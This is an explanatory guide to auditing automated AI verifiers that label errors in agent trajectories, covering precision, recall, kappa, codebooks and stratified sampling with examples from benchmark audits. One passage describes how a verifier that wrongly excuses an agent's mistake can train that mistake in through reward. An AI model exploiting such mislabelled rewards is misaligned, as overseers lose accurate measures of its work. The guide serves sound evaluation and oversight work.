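# Checking automated error labels with small expert audits

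## What an audit of error labels measures

Developers of AI systems often use one AI system to check the work of another. The checking system, a *verifier*, is also called a judge, a grader or a scanner. It is a language model that reads an answer, or the record of a task that an AI agent attempted, and reports what went wrong, such as a false claim, a wrong click or a website that did not load. An agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, choosing each step based on the last result. The record of the agent's actions and the responses they received is a *trajectory*. An *error label* is a verifier's report that a particular kind of error occurred.

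Teams use verifiers mainly because evaluation runs can involve more text than people can read by hand. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) notes that runs can take between 100 million and a billion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) per task. But verifiers also make mistakes, and an *audit* measures how often. Experts judge a sample of the cases that the verifier has labelled, and the auditors compare the experts' judgements with the verifier's labels.

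### What error labels are used for

The most visible use is the benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an agent completes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for web tasks and used it to rescore runs that the benchmarks' own verifiers had already scored. On the WebVoyager benchmark, the original verifier passed 74.6% of the runs by the agent Fara-7B. Under the new verifier, 37.9% of the same runs counted as achieving the user's goal.

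Researchers also use error labels to compute statistics about why agents fail. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used language models to search 1,634 trajectories from three benchmarks for specific kinds of problems. They reported that agents met at least one environmental barrier, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), separate instances of Anthropic's model Claude each annotated one of 96 trajectories. A mechanical check confirmed that all the records followed the required format. This check is useful, but it doesn't show whether the recorded events happened.

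A wrong label can do more lasting damage in training. Developers run an agent on many tasks and adjust it towards the behaviour that earned a high reward, which often comes from a verifier. The verifier of Rosset and colleagues gives two scores, one for how well the agent worked and one for whether the user got the result. An agent that meets a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep automated visitors out) and reports it clearly keeps full marks on the first score, because the obstacle was outside its control. If the verifier reports a CAPTCHA when the agent had merely overlooked a button, the agent gets credit for its mistake, and training makes that mistake more likely next time.

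Verifiers also check factual claims, usually by comparing each sentence of an answer with a set of trusted documents. The claims they flag need checking too. In a medical audit for *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only about half of the flagged claims were real errors.

### One reported failure, four possible sources

Take an invented case. A tester asks an agent for the price of an adult weekend ticket at a city aquarium. The trajectory has five steps:

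1. The agent searches for the aquarium and opens its ticket page.
2. A CAPTCHA covers the page.
3. The agent reloads the page.
4. The agent reads a price list.
5. The agent answers "$24".

The verifier reports a failed run and labels it "environment failure", giving as the reason that a CAPTCHA blocked the ticket page. The five lines leave out the details needed to judge whether that is right.

- **The agent.** The reload cleared the CAPTCHA. The list showed $28 for adults and $24 for children, and the agent read the wrong row. This is an *agent error*, an avoidable mistake that caused or contributed to the failure.
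- **The environment.** The CAPTCHA stayed. The only list within reach was an old copy on a travel site, with nothing to mark it as old. This is an *environment failure*, a condition outside the agent's control that prevented success.
- **The task.** The reload cleared the CAPTCHA and the agent read the current adult price correctly. The aquarium had cut it from $28 to $24 a month earlier, and the test still expected $28. This is a *task defect*, a fault in the instructions, the expected answer or the scoring rule.
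- **The verifier.** The reload cleared the CAPTCHA, $24 was the right price, and the test expected $24. The verifier took the obstacle in step 2 for the end of the attempt and reported a failure that had not occurred.

The verifier's label is identical in all four versions and correct in one.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agent had failed in 122 of them. In 16, the benchmark's checker had rejected an acceptable result, such as a correct list of five book recommendations from a forum. In 7, the task or its environment made success impossible. For example, one agent looking for a restaurant met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA, and another had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The evidence was inconclusive for the other 5. Because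 the sample included only recorded failures, it can't be used to estimate how often the benchmarks passed runs that should have failed.

Faults of this kind can change a score substantially. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer-service agents. Language models proposed suspect tasks and people checked each one, finding faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Excluding those 25 raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

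The fourth source, the verifier itself, gets less attention, perhaps because people use it to look for the other three. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, warn that scanners sometimes report content clearly absent from the record. They recommend making the scanner cite the passage it relies on, which reduces such false claims and makes the remaining ones easier to catch.

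### The two-by-two table

Auditors take one error label at a time and sort each case by whether the verifier gave the label and whether the error was really there. To judge whether the error was there, they need a *reference label*, the judgement that the audit treats as correct. It normally comes from experts after they have resolved their disagreements, and it can itself be wrong. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which two language models had disagreed, and gave the same verdict on 85.6% of the 104.

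A case to which the verifier gave the label is *flagged*; all others are *unflagged*. Every case then falls into one of four cells.

| | Reference label: error present | Reference label: error absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by the verifier** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) | TP + FP |
| **Unflagged** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) | FN + TN |
| **Total** | TP + FN | FP + TN | N |

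Four measures come from these cells:

- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that truly have the error: TP / (TP + FP).
- *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of all true errors that the verifier flagged: TP / (TP + FN).
- *Specificity* is the share of cases without the error that the verifier left unflagged: TN / (TN + FP).
- *Prevalence* is the true share of cases that have the error: (TP + FN) / N.

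Reviewers can estimate precision from the top row alone, without opening any unflagged cases, but they need the bottom row as well to estimate recall. Many checks cover only the flagged cases, since those are the natural ones to review. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, had people examine a sample of flagged logs to validate their tool's precision. This kind of check can show that the flags are correct, but not how many cases the tool missed. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise reviewing a sample of non-detections too.

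Some publications report a "false positive rate" instead of specificity. This usually means FP / (FP + TN), which is one minus specificity. Readers easily mistake it for the share of flags that are false, which is one minus precision and can have a very different value.

### Why high accuracy can hide a useless verifier

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the verifier labelled correctly, (TP + TN) / N. People quote it more readily than any other figure, but it misleads when errors are rare. Suppose a tool broke in 10 of 500 runs, a prevalence of 2%. Verifier A never flags anything, so it misses all 10 broken runs but is still 98% accurate. Verifier B flags 25 runs and is right about 8 of them, so it finds most of the broken runs, yet its accuracy is lower, at 96.2%.

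| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 8 |
| False positives | 0 | 17 |
| False negatives | 10 | 2 |
| True negatives | 490 | 473 |
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 96.2% |
| Precision | undefined (no flags) | 32% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
| Specificity | 100% | 96.5% |

Verifier A is more accurate than verifier B but useless. With verifier B, an engineer can find eight of the ten breakages by reading 25 runs instead of 500. The two readings of "false positive" give very different rates for verifier B. It wrongly flags 3.5% of the sound runs (17 of 490), while 68% of its flags are false (17 of 25).

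Precision depends on how common the error is, even when the verifier's recall and specificity stay the same. If verifier B were used on a test in which the tool broke in 250 of 500 runs, it would flag 200 real breakages and only about 9 sound runs. Its precision would be about 96%, up from 32%. A precision figure from one benchmark therefore does not apply to another in which the error is more or less common.

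One common correction is *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement between two raters beyond what their label frequencies would produce by chance. If *p* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). Verifier A scores exactly zero because it never flags anything, so all of its 98% agreement with the reference labels is expected by chance. Verifier B scores about 0.44.

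*AlphaDiana* (2026), which describes a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, shows the gap between raw agreement and kappa. Two people and a language model labelled failed trajectories with a list of 17 error codes. The model agreed with the people on 88.0% of decisions, but kappa was only 0.538, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. The two people did no better with each other (86.8%, with a kappa of 0.472). This is a respectable result for the model, but it suggests that the codes are hard to apply consistently.

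Accuracy also doesn't show whether a verifier's mistakes are mostly passing failed runs or rejecting successful ones. Rosset and colleagues tested WebVoyager's verifier on 140 expert-labelled runs, first with the language model GPT-4o and then with the newer GPT-5.2. Accuracy rose only from 67% to 70%, but the share of failed runs that the verifier passed fell from 45% to 10%, and the share of successful runs that it rejected rose from 24% to 44%. This change would suit someone choosing training data, who mainly wants to avoid rewarding failure, but it might not suit someone who wants a fair estimate of what the agent can do.

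### The running example: 1,000 failed runs

Suppose a team has tested a web agent and collected 1,000 failed runs. Nobody has time to read them all, so an automated verifier reads each trajectory and labels 200 runs "environment failure" and 800 "agent error". The team is about to report that the environment caused 20% of the failures, and to use that figure to decide whether its engineers should repair the test sites or improve the agent.

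The label under study is "environment failure", so the 200 runs are flagged and the 800 are unflagged. The team can fill in only the right-hand column of the table before an audit.

| | Truly an environment failure | Not an environment failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled "environment failure"** | ? | ? | 200 |
| **Labelled "agent error"** | ? | ? | 800 |
| **Total** | ? | ? | 1,000 |

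An audit of a small sample from each row has to answer three questions:

1. How many of the 200 "environment failure" labels are real?
2. How many of the 800 "agent error" labels are wrong, because an environment failure in fact prevented success?
3. What is the true number of environment failures among the 1,000 runs?

The verifier's precision is the first answer divided by 200. The third answer is the sum of the first two, and recall is the first answer divided by the third.

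The second question is the easiest to neglect, but it matters a lot because the unflagged group is four times as large. If 5% of the 800 "agent error" labels should have been environment failures, the team has missed 40 of them. It would wrongly count the same number if a fifth of the 200 flags were false.

Mistakes in the two rows can also cancel out. If 150 of the 200 flags were real and the other row contained 50 environment failures that the verifier had missed, the true total would be 200 and the reported 20% would be correct, even though the verifier had mislabelled 100 runs. The team could still publish the percentage, but it could not safely use the individual labels to decide which runs to repeat or which to excuse when training the agent.

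## Defining the labels and the unit of review

The team with 1,000 failed runs wants to know how many were environment failures. Two careful reviewers could reach different totals from the same runs. One might count every broken page while the other counts runs, or one might blame the website for an obstacle that the other thinks the agent should have worked around. The team therefore has to write down its definitions before anyone reads a case.

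### What counts as one case

The *unit of review* is whatever receives one judgement in the audit. It can be a whole run, a single step, a single factual claim, or an underlying fault that appears in several places. The choice of unit sometimes depends on the error. Dubois and colleagues point out that a tool timeout is visible in a single tool call, but a reviewer needs the full conversation to see that an agent contradicted itself.

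The choice of unit can change the count several times over. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) marked every point at which an agent stopped making progress towards a correct outcome. They found 295 such points, or nearly seven per run, in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several specialised agents share a task. An auditor who checked 200 of these labels could report a sample of 200, although the labels would come from at most 44 runs.

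Some annotation rules deliberately mark the same mistake more than once. For *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators looked for the steps that contributed to a failure. When an agent kept sending a query that had already failed, they marked every attempt after the first, so an agent that sent the same failing query six times would get five marks. This is sensible for showing where a run went wrong, but the five marks aren't independent errors.

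Duplicates also arise when several verifiers report the same fault. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, used five language models to look for defects in benchmark tasks. Among the findings that matched no known defect, 24 looked like strong candidates, but removing duplicates left five groups, each concerning one task.

Counting all 24 findings as separate cases would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If the findings within each of the five groups are right or wrong together, and the groups are of similar size, the 24 findings carry about as much information as five independent cases. The random error of an estimated share shrinks with the square root of the number of independent cases, so a margin of error calculated for 24 would be too narrow by a factor of √(24/5), or about 2.2.

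Tu and colleagues told their models to merge findings that a single repair would resolve (the *one-fix test*) and to split any finding that contained two separate problems (the *split test*). The researchers also split the reference labels, dividing human experts' revisions to 17 tasks in one benchmark into 24 separate issues.

The natural unit of review for the 1,000 failed runs is the run, because the team wants to publish a share of runs. Suppose one ticket site was down for an afternoon and accounts for 30 of the 200 "environment failure" flags. All 30 runs really failed, so all 30 belong in the share. But together they provide little more evidence than a single case would that the verifier can recognise an environment failure. Reviewers should note the site and the suspected fault next to each judgement so that the team can group related runs later.

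### Writing the codebook

A *codebook* is the document that reviewers follow when they assign labels. It defines each label, but a one-sentence definition rarely settles difficult cases. Barke and colleagues turned each of their nine failure categories into a few yes-or-no questions. For example, reviewers can easily confuse departing from a good plan with following a bad one, so the deciding question is whether the plan was correct. When three annotators separately applied the categories to 30 runs, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.89 across the three pairs of annotators, which is very high for this kind of work.

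Dubois and colleagues recommend including examples that match each label and examples that don't. The most useful examples lie near the boundary, such as a CAPTCHA that disappears after a reload. They also advise keeping everything that affects the meaning of a label in one document, separate from instructions about procedure or output format. In an audit, the verifier and the experts need to work from the same definitions, or some of the verifier's apparent mistakes will only be differences in wording. If the verifier has already run with a looser definition, the experts should use the one that will accompany the published figure, since readers will rely on it to interpret the figure.

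A codebook also needs *precedence rules* for cases that fit two labels. In the benchmark audit by Tu and colleagues, when a defect could lie in either a task's instructions or its reference solution, the models had to choose the instructions, on the grounds that benchmark authors most often leave assumptions unstated there. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents over several rounds of work, has a label for agents that ignore earlier files or corrections. Annotators use it only when a simple missed requirement doesn't explain the failure better. Rules like these are partly arbitrary and move cases from one label's total to another's, so anyone who publishes the totals should also publish the rules.

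Finally, reviewers need to be able to say that they can't tell. If the record lacks the page that the agent saw, a forced choice is a guess that nobody can later distinguish from a real judgement. Barke and colleagues let their automated judge answer "inconclusive". For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators marked each attribution as confident or uncertain, then discussed cases until they all agreed. This records the doubt but still gives every run one answer. An "undecidable" label leaves the case open, as Dong and colleagues did with 5 of their 150 runs. It differs from "other", which is for cases where the evidence is clear but no label fits. Some codebooks need finer distinctions, and the cardiology audit used four classes.

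An entry for the running example might look like this:

| Part of the entry | "Environment failure" |
|---|---|
| Unit | One failed run |
| Definition | A condition outside the agent's control prevented success |
| Example that counts | The only site with the answer returns a server error on every attempt until the run ends |
| Example that does not count | A CAPTCHA clears after a reload, and the agent then misreads the price |
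| Precedence | If a competent agent could still have finished with the same tools and time, choose "agent error" and note the obstacle as a contributing cause |
| Faulty test | If the expected answer or scoring rule was wrong, choose "task defect", which counts as "not an environment failure" |
| Undecidable | The record lacks the page content or error message needed to judge |

The precedence rule is the hardest to apply, because reviewers have to decide which causes the agent could have controlled.

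### When a failure has several causes

Many failed runs contain both an obstacle and a mistake. A codebook can deal with this in three main ways.

| Scheme | What the reviewer records | What the totals mean |
|---|---|---|
| Single cause | One label per failed run | Shares add up to 100% |
| Primary and contributing causes | One main label, plus any others that have their own evidence | Primary shares add up to 100%; contributing causes have a separate count |
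| Unranked causes | Every label that applies, each at most once per run | Shares can add up to more than 100% |

Single-cause schemes usually label the earliest error that mattered. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) examines failures by robots that move around and handle objects. Its reviewers label the earliest error that stayed unresolved and kept the robot from completing the task, rather than that error's later consequences. In a check of 30 episodes, the majority verdict of three reviewers matched the original detailed label in 27.

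Even "earliest" needs a definition. Barke and colleagues choose the first failure from which the agent never recovers. They describe one run from an earlier dataset, Who&When, whose annotators had blamed a step that the system later corrected by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. The run became unrecoverable only afterwards, when an agent made an error about a file path. The two datasets therefore each name a different single cause for this run.

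Adding contributing labels to a primary label preserves more information. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), reviewers read 263 failures and gave each a primary label for the earliest mistake that the evidence supported and that explained the outcome. They added secondary labels for problems that had their own supporting evidence, such as further patching of code that was already broken. *From Assistant to Agent* (2026), a study of agents that test computer systems for security holes, uses unranked labels. Two researchers assigned any of nine root causes to each failed run, counting each cause at most once per run so that an agent repeating one mistake could not inflate the total.

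The most direct evidence of how often this choice matters comes from In, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs, marked every step that they thought had led to the failure, and described what the agent should have done instead. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and one marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement came from differing but reasonable expectations about how to do the task. For example, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first may blame a different step than one who accepts an attempt to write code. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no guiding perspective, and a precedence rule would probably have reduced the disagreement.

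Language models disagree in a similar way. *ReCast* (2026) had three models each name a single root-cause step in each of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, about half, and two of the three agreed on another 346. People decided the other 384. Some of this disagreement is surely model error, so it is weaker evidence of real ambiguity than disagreement among experts.

The high kappa that Barke and colleagues report is consistent with these findings, because a good precedence rule leads reviewers to choose the same category even when a run has several failures. Their annotators agreed on the category under a detailed rule, although 68% of the Magentic-One runs contained at least two failures.

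If the reference label allows only one cause, a verifier that names a different but real cause gets no credit. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with ratings of toxic comments in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Under the usual forced-choice method, a rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable has to pick one, and a model facing the same choice may pick the other. The researchers compared this with a method that lets raters select every reasonable answer. The model that looked best under forced choice performed about a third worse than the one they would have chosen by accounting for ambiguity. The effect on failure labels may well be smaller, because toxicity is more a matter of opinion than a crashed server is.

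A primary label with contributing causes is probably the best choice for the team in the running example. Suppose the environment alone caused 12 of 100 failed runs, the agent alone caused 80, and an obstacle in the environment combined with an avoidable mistake by the agent caused the other 8. The environment's share is 12% or 20%, depending on whether the codebook counts those 8 runs as environment failures. If reviewers record both causes for those runs, the team can report both figures.

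### Right verdict, wrong reason

Verifiers usually give a reason along with their label. Auditors have to decide in advance whether to give credit for a correct label alone (*verdict matching*) or only if the verifier also identifies the actual fault (*cause matching*).

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench, which tests whether AI agents can find faults in coding benchmarks. It takes its reference labels from the benchmarks' own updates, because authors who publish a corrected version in effect acknowledge a list of defects in the old one. Buchanan, Linderman and Re describe an update of this kind in *Benchmarks as Software*. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and released the fixes as version 2.1. Task Verification Bench gives an agent only the original material and checks whether it can identify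 the acknowledged defect.

GPT-5.4, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found between 35% and 60% of the defects across SWE-bench, which uses real software issues, and two parts of Terminal-Bench when it also had to identify the correct cause. Counting only the verdict overstated recall by up to 54 percentage points. At that gap, a verifier that correctly diagnosed 40% of the defects would appear to find 94%. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the recall figures may be out of date, but the difference between the two scoring rules would still need checking for any new verifier.

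Suppose a task is unsolvable because a file is missing. A verifier that calls the task defective because its time limit is too short has the right verdict, but extending the time limit will not fix the task. Under verdict matching, a verifier that called every task defective would have perfect recall.

The acknowledged defects are a convenient reference, but they are incomplete, because a verifier may find a real fault that the authors have not yet noticed. In the audit by Tu and colleagues, all five models flagged a reference solution that silently dropped two samples from the data, which the expert revisions had not mentioned. We can therefore use a list of known defects to measure how many of them a verifier finds, but not how many of its other reports are false.

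Cause matching also needs a rule for near misses. Tu and colleagues counted a match as exact if the model identified the same root cause as the experts, and as partial if it only pointed to the right area. Of the 24 issues the experts identified, Gemini 3.0 Flash matched 11 exactly (45.8%) and 23 (95.8%) when partial matches were included. It also reported 114 findings in 50 tasks, more than any of the other models, which gave it more chances to come close to a real issue. For near misses in location, Barke and colleagues reported accuracy for the exact step and for answers within one, three or five steps of it. Auditors should choose the main measure before they see the results, so that they can't pick the one that makes the verifier look best.

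A correct verdict might still be good evidence of sound reasoning if the two usually went together. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, tested whether they do for language models that look for security flaws in code. In one of their examples, a program uses memory that it has already released (a *use-after-free* bug). The model correctly reported the bug but gave the wrong location, because it relied on an outdated comment about what another function did. An engineer who followed the explanation could have repaired the wrong line.

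The researchers first had two security experts read the explanations that four models gave for 64 pairs of functions, each with a vulnerable and a patched version. The models judged correctly whether a function was vulnerable in 46% to 60% of cases, but their recall for the correct type of flaw was only 3% to 16%. In a larger experiment, six models had to set out their reasoning in a fixed format that software could check. The checks found errors about equally often behind right and wrong verdicts. In each group, for example, 39% had mistakes about changes in the state of memory and 31% had missing steps. The checks count incomplete records as errors, so not every error would have misled a reader. Still, in this setting a correct verdict was almost no evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound.

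The team with 1,000 failed runs needs only correct verdicts to estimate the overall share of environment failures. It also needs cause matching if engineers will use the labels to repair the test sites, because they have to know the right fault. Reviewers can record the two judgements in separate columns with little extra work. Suppose they read 20 flagged runs and find 16 real environment failures, but in 4 of those 16 the verifier gave a CAPTCHA as the cause when the login page had never loaded. Precision is then 80% for the verdict and 60% for the cause.

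### Why criteria shift, and when to freeze them

Reviewers often change their criteria once they start reading. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. In its study, nine practitioners graded the output of a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad.

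Drift in reviewers' standards is a particular danger when they read all the flagged cases before the unflagged ones. If they become stricter along the way, the two groups will seem to differ even where the runs are alike.

Revising the criteria after reading some cases is the obvious response, but a codebook revised around 30 runs may fit those 30 unusually well. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar shifts in people's criteria, with people more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability once they had seen the outputs. It raises the question of how far such changes reflect a better understanding of the task and how far they are reactions to those particular outputs.

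The usual solution is to run a pilot round, freeze the codebook and then label fresh cases. *AI Evals*, a guide for practitioners, recommends making open-ended notes on at least 30 records before writing a detailed rubric, and continuing until new records stop revealing new kinds of failure. For validating an automated judge, it recommends setting aside 40% to 45% of the labelled examples for a single final test. It also tells reviewers to describe problems first and ask why they happened later. That works well for a product team deciding what to fix, but reviewers auditing "environment failure" labels can't postpone that question, because they are checking whether the label gives the right cause.

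Barke and colleagues followed this sequence closely. They developed their categories on runs from three systems until new runs showed no new kinds of failure. Then they froze the definitions, relabelled the earlier runs, and applied the definitions to 45 runs from other datasets that they had not used to develop the categories.

Readers should check which cases an agreement figure comes from. In *From Assistant to Agent*, two researchers labelled the same 60 runs and merged their labels into the nine root causes before moving on to the full set. They report a kappa of 0.71 for the 60 runs, calculated after converting their original labels to the merged categories. This is a useful check of the pilot, but agreement could be lower on new runs because the 60 runs helped to shape the categories. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for language models used as judges, includes questions about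 whether the evaluation criteria changed after tuning and what made the developers stop.

In the running example, the team could pilot its codebook on about 30 failed runs from an earlier test of the same agent, which would leave all 1,000 runs untouched for the audit. Two experts would label the pilot runs separately, compare their answers and rewrite any entry they had read differently. They could stop when the remaining disagreements came from gaps in the records rather than the codebook's wording. If a new kind of case turns up after the codebook is frozen, reviewers can label it "other" and describe it. If a definition has to change, the team should issue a new version of the codebook and re-read every case it judged under the old one.

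## Drawing the sample: which cases and how many

Once the codebook is frozen, the team must choose which of its 1,000 failed runs the experts will read. Suppose the experts have time for 100. How the team picks those 100 determines which measures it can estimate, and the number it takes from each group determines how precise the estimates are.

### Four ways to choose the cases

In a *simple random sample*, every run has the same chance of selection. The results apply to all 1,000 runs without adjustment, so the team can estimate precision, recall, specificity and prevalence from the same 100 cases. But a random sample has roughly the same proportions as the full set, so it would contain only about 20 runs labelled "environment failure", too few for a useful estimate of precision. The problem is worse for rare errors. An error that occurred in 2% of all runs would appear in only about two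 of the 100 sampled.

*Stratified sampling* avoids this by fixing the number of cases drawn from each group, or stratum. The most useful strata for an audit are usually the verifier's labels. The team could draw 50 of the 200 flagged runs and 50 of the 800 unflagged runs. It can still estimate all four measures if it weights each stratum by its real size.

Auditors can also stratify by task, website or benchmark to report results for each one separately. Mohl and colleagues combined this with the verifier's label, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from every benchmark. But if the 1,000 runs came from ten websites, a sample of 100 would give only five runs for each combination of website and label, too few to judge the verifier on any one site. The team could instead set the number of runs for each label, then spread those runs across websites. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific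 Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) did something similar in an expert check of its automated judges, dividing the cases evenly among the judges' output levels and then spreading them across six scientific fields.

A fourth method concentrates on cases where two verifiers disagree, since at least one of them must be wrong. If the labels are yes or no, a random sample of the disagreements is enough to compare the verifiers' accuracy, because they are either both right or both wrong on every other case. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 1,000 runs, and experts read 40 of those and side with the first verifier in 30. The first verifier is then right in about 75 of the 100 disagreements and the second in about 25, so the first is about five percentage points more accurate overall. This doesn't give the accuracy of either one, because nobody has checked the 900 runs on which they agree, and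 two language models can easily make the same mistake.

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between two sets of answers to choose cases for physicians to review. They audited MedCalc-Bench, which tests how well models calculate medical scores from patient notes. Its reference answers came partly from GPT-4. The researchers had a newer model recalculate the answers, then picked 50 cases from a list ranked by how far the old and new answers differed. Physicians agreed with the new answer in 37 cases and with the original in 10.

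The original answers were therefore right only 20% of the time in this sample. The researchers estimated that at least 27% of the original answers in the full test set of 1,047 cases were probably wrong, which would leave up to 73% right. The 50 cases are good evidence that the new answers are better where the two sets conflict most, but 20% is a very poor estimate of the benchmark's overall accuracy.

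An auditor can avoid this problem and still focus on disagreements by stratifying the cases by whether the verifiers agree. The auditor then samples the cases on which they agree at a lower but known rate.

### Why flagged cases alone can't give recall

As the two-by-two table showed, flagged cases alone are enough to estimate precision but not recall. Medical researchers call the error that comes from ignoring this *partial verification bias*. It arises when patients who test positive on a new test are more likely to receive the definitive test than those who test negative.

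In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Most patients with an abnormal scan then have a biopsy, but few of the others do.

| | All patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | No cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal scan** | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| **Normal scan** | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

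If we count only the patients who had a biopsy, the scan's recall is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal scans. A correction by Begg and Greenes takes the share of biopsied patients who had cancer, separately for each scan result, and applies it to all patients with that result. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 patients with abnormal scans (two thirds) and 50 among the 400 with normal scans (an eighth). Recall then falls to 67/117, or 57%, and specificity rises to 91%.

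Precision is 50/75, or 67%, both before and after the correction, provided that only the automated label influences which runs reviewers check. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* states the same condition for medical tests, where only the test result may influence who receives the definitive check. If reviewers pick the flagged runs that look most interesting, or skip the long ones, the estimate of precision can be biased too.

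If experts read only flagged cases, they find no missed errors, so every verifier with at least one correct flag appears to have 100% recall. Medical researchers have often overlooked this problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major journals that found verification bias in 54% of them.

A single case can change the corrected recall substantially. Cronin and Vickers varied the number of cancers found among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. The corrected recall was 77% with two cancers, 87% with one, and 100% with none, so changing one patient out of 500 moved the result by at least ten percentage points. The sample of unflagged cases therefore has to be large enough to find more than one or two missed errors, if there are any.

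### Recording each case's chance of selection

In the running example, each flagged run has a one in four chance of selection (50 of 200), and each unflagged run has a one in sixteen chance (50 of 800). A flagged run in the sample therefore represents 4 runs, and an unflagged run represents 16.

Suppose the experts find 30 environment failures among the 50 flagged runs and 4 among the 50 unflagged runs. Someone who ignored the selection chances would report that 34% of the failures came from the environment. The weighted figure is 18.4%, because the 30 represent 120 runs and the 4 represent 64.

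When the team takes the sample, it needs to record the size of each stratum, the number of runs drawn from it and the rule for drawing them, since these details may be impossible to reconstruct later. A short program with a fixed random seed makes the draw repeatable and makes it harder for someone to replace an awkward run with an easier one. If a selected run has a damaged record, the reviewers should keep it in the sample and label it "undecidable".

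Repeated runs of the same task often fail for the same reason, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. If the sample contains *m* runs from each task, and the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of one task is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Statisticians call this factor the *design effect*. For example, five runs of each of ten tasks, with a correlation of 0.5, have a design effect of 3, so the 50 runs provide about as much information as 17 independent runs.

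One solution is to draw tasks first and then one run from each selected task. If every task is equally likely to be drawn, a run from a task with 30 flagged runs is one-thirtieth as likely to be selected as a run that is its task's only flagged run, so it needs 30 times the weight. Very unequal weights reduce precision, so this method works best when tasks have similar numbers of runs.

Adjusting the calculation afterwards is less reliable in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated small tests with questions in related groups. Even when they used standard errors designed for grouped data, the confidence intervals contained the true value too rarely.

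### A stratified audit in practice: MemGuard

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores lessons from an agent's past tasks for later use. A verifier first labels each finished trajectory a success, a failure or uncertain, so that the agent doesn't learn from a mistake that looked like a success. To test the verifier, the researchers sampled 100 trajectories for each combination of four benchmarks and two models, or 800 in total. In each set of 100, they aimed for 40 labelled success, 32 failure and 28 uncertain.

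Two of the researchers judged every case and settled their disagreements by discussion. The final judgements matched the verifier's labels in 86% of cases for the model Qwen-3.5-Plus and 83% for the weaker Qwen-3.5-Flash. In 60 of the 800 cases, the verifier had labelled a trajectory a success when it was unsupported or had failed. If every group met its target, 320 cases had the success label, and about 19% of those labels were wrong. This figure is more informative than overall agreement for a system that reuses successes.

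The 86% and 83% come from a sample with a fixed mix of labels, which may differ from the verifier's normal mix. Suppose a verifier is right about 90% of its success and failure labels but only 70% of its uncertain ones. In a 40/32/28 sample, where 28% of the labels are "uncertain", it would be right 84% of the time. If only 5% of its labels in ordinary use were "uncertain", it would be right 89% of the time. The researchers could correct for this by weighting each label's result by how often the verifier normally gives that label.

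Some groups may contain fewer than 28 uncertain cases, or too few of another label. MemGuard's rule was to fill the gap from the nearest *confidence band*, meaning cases with similar verifier confidence. This keeps each group at 100 cases and probably adds useful borderline ones. But the added cases have a different chance of selection from others with the same label, and they may be harder than average. Nobody can calculate correct weights unless auditors record which cases they added and how many were available.

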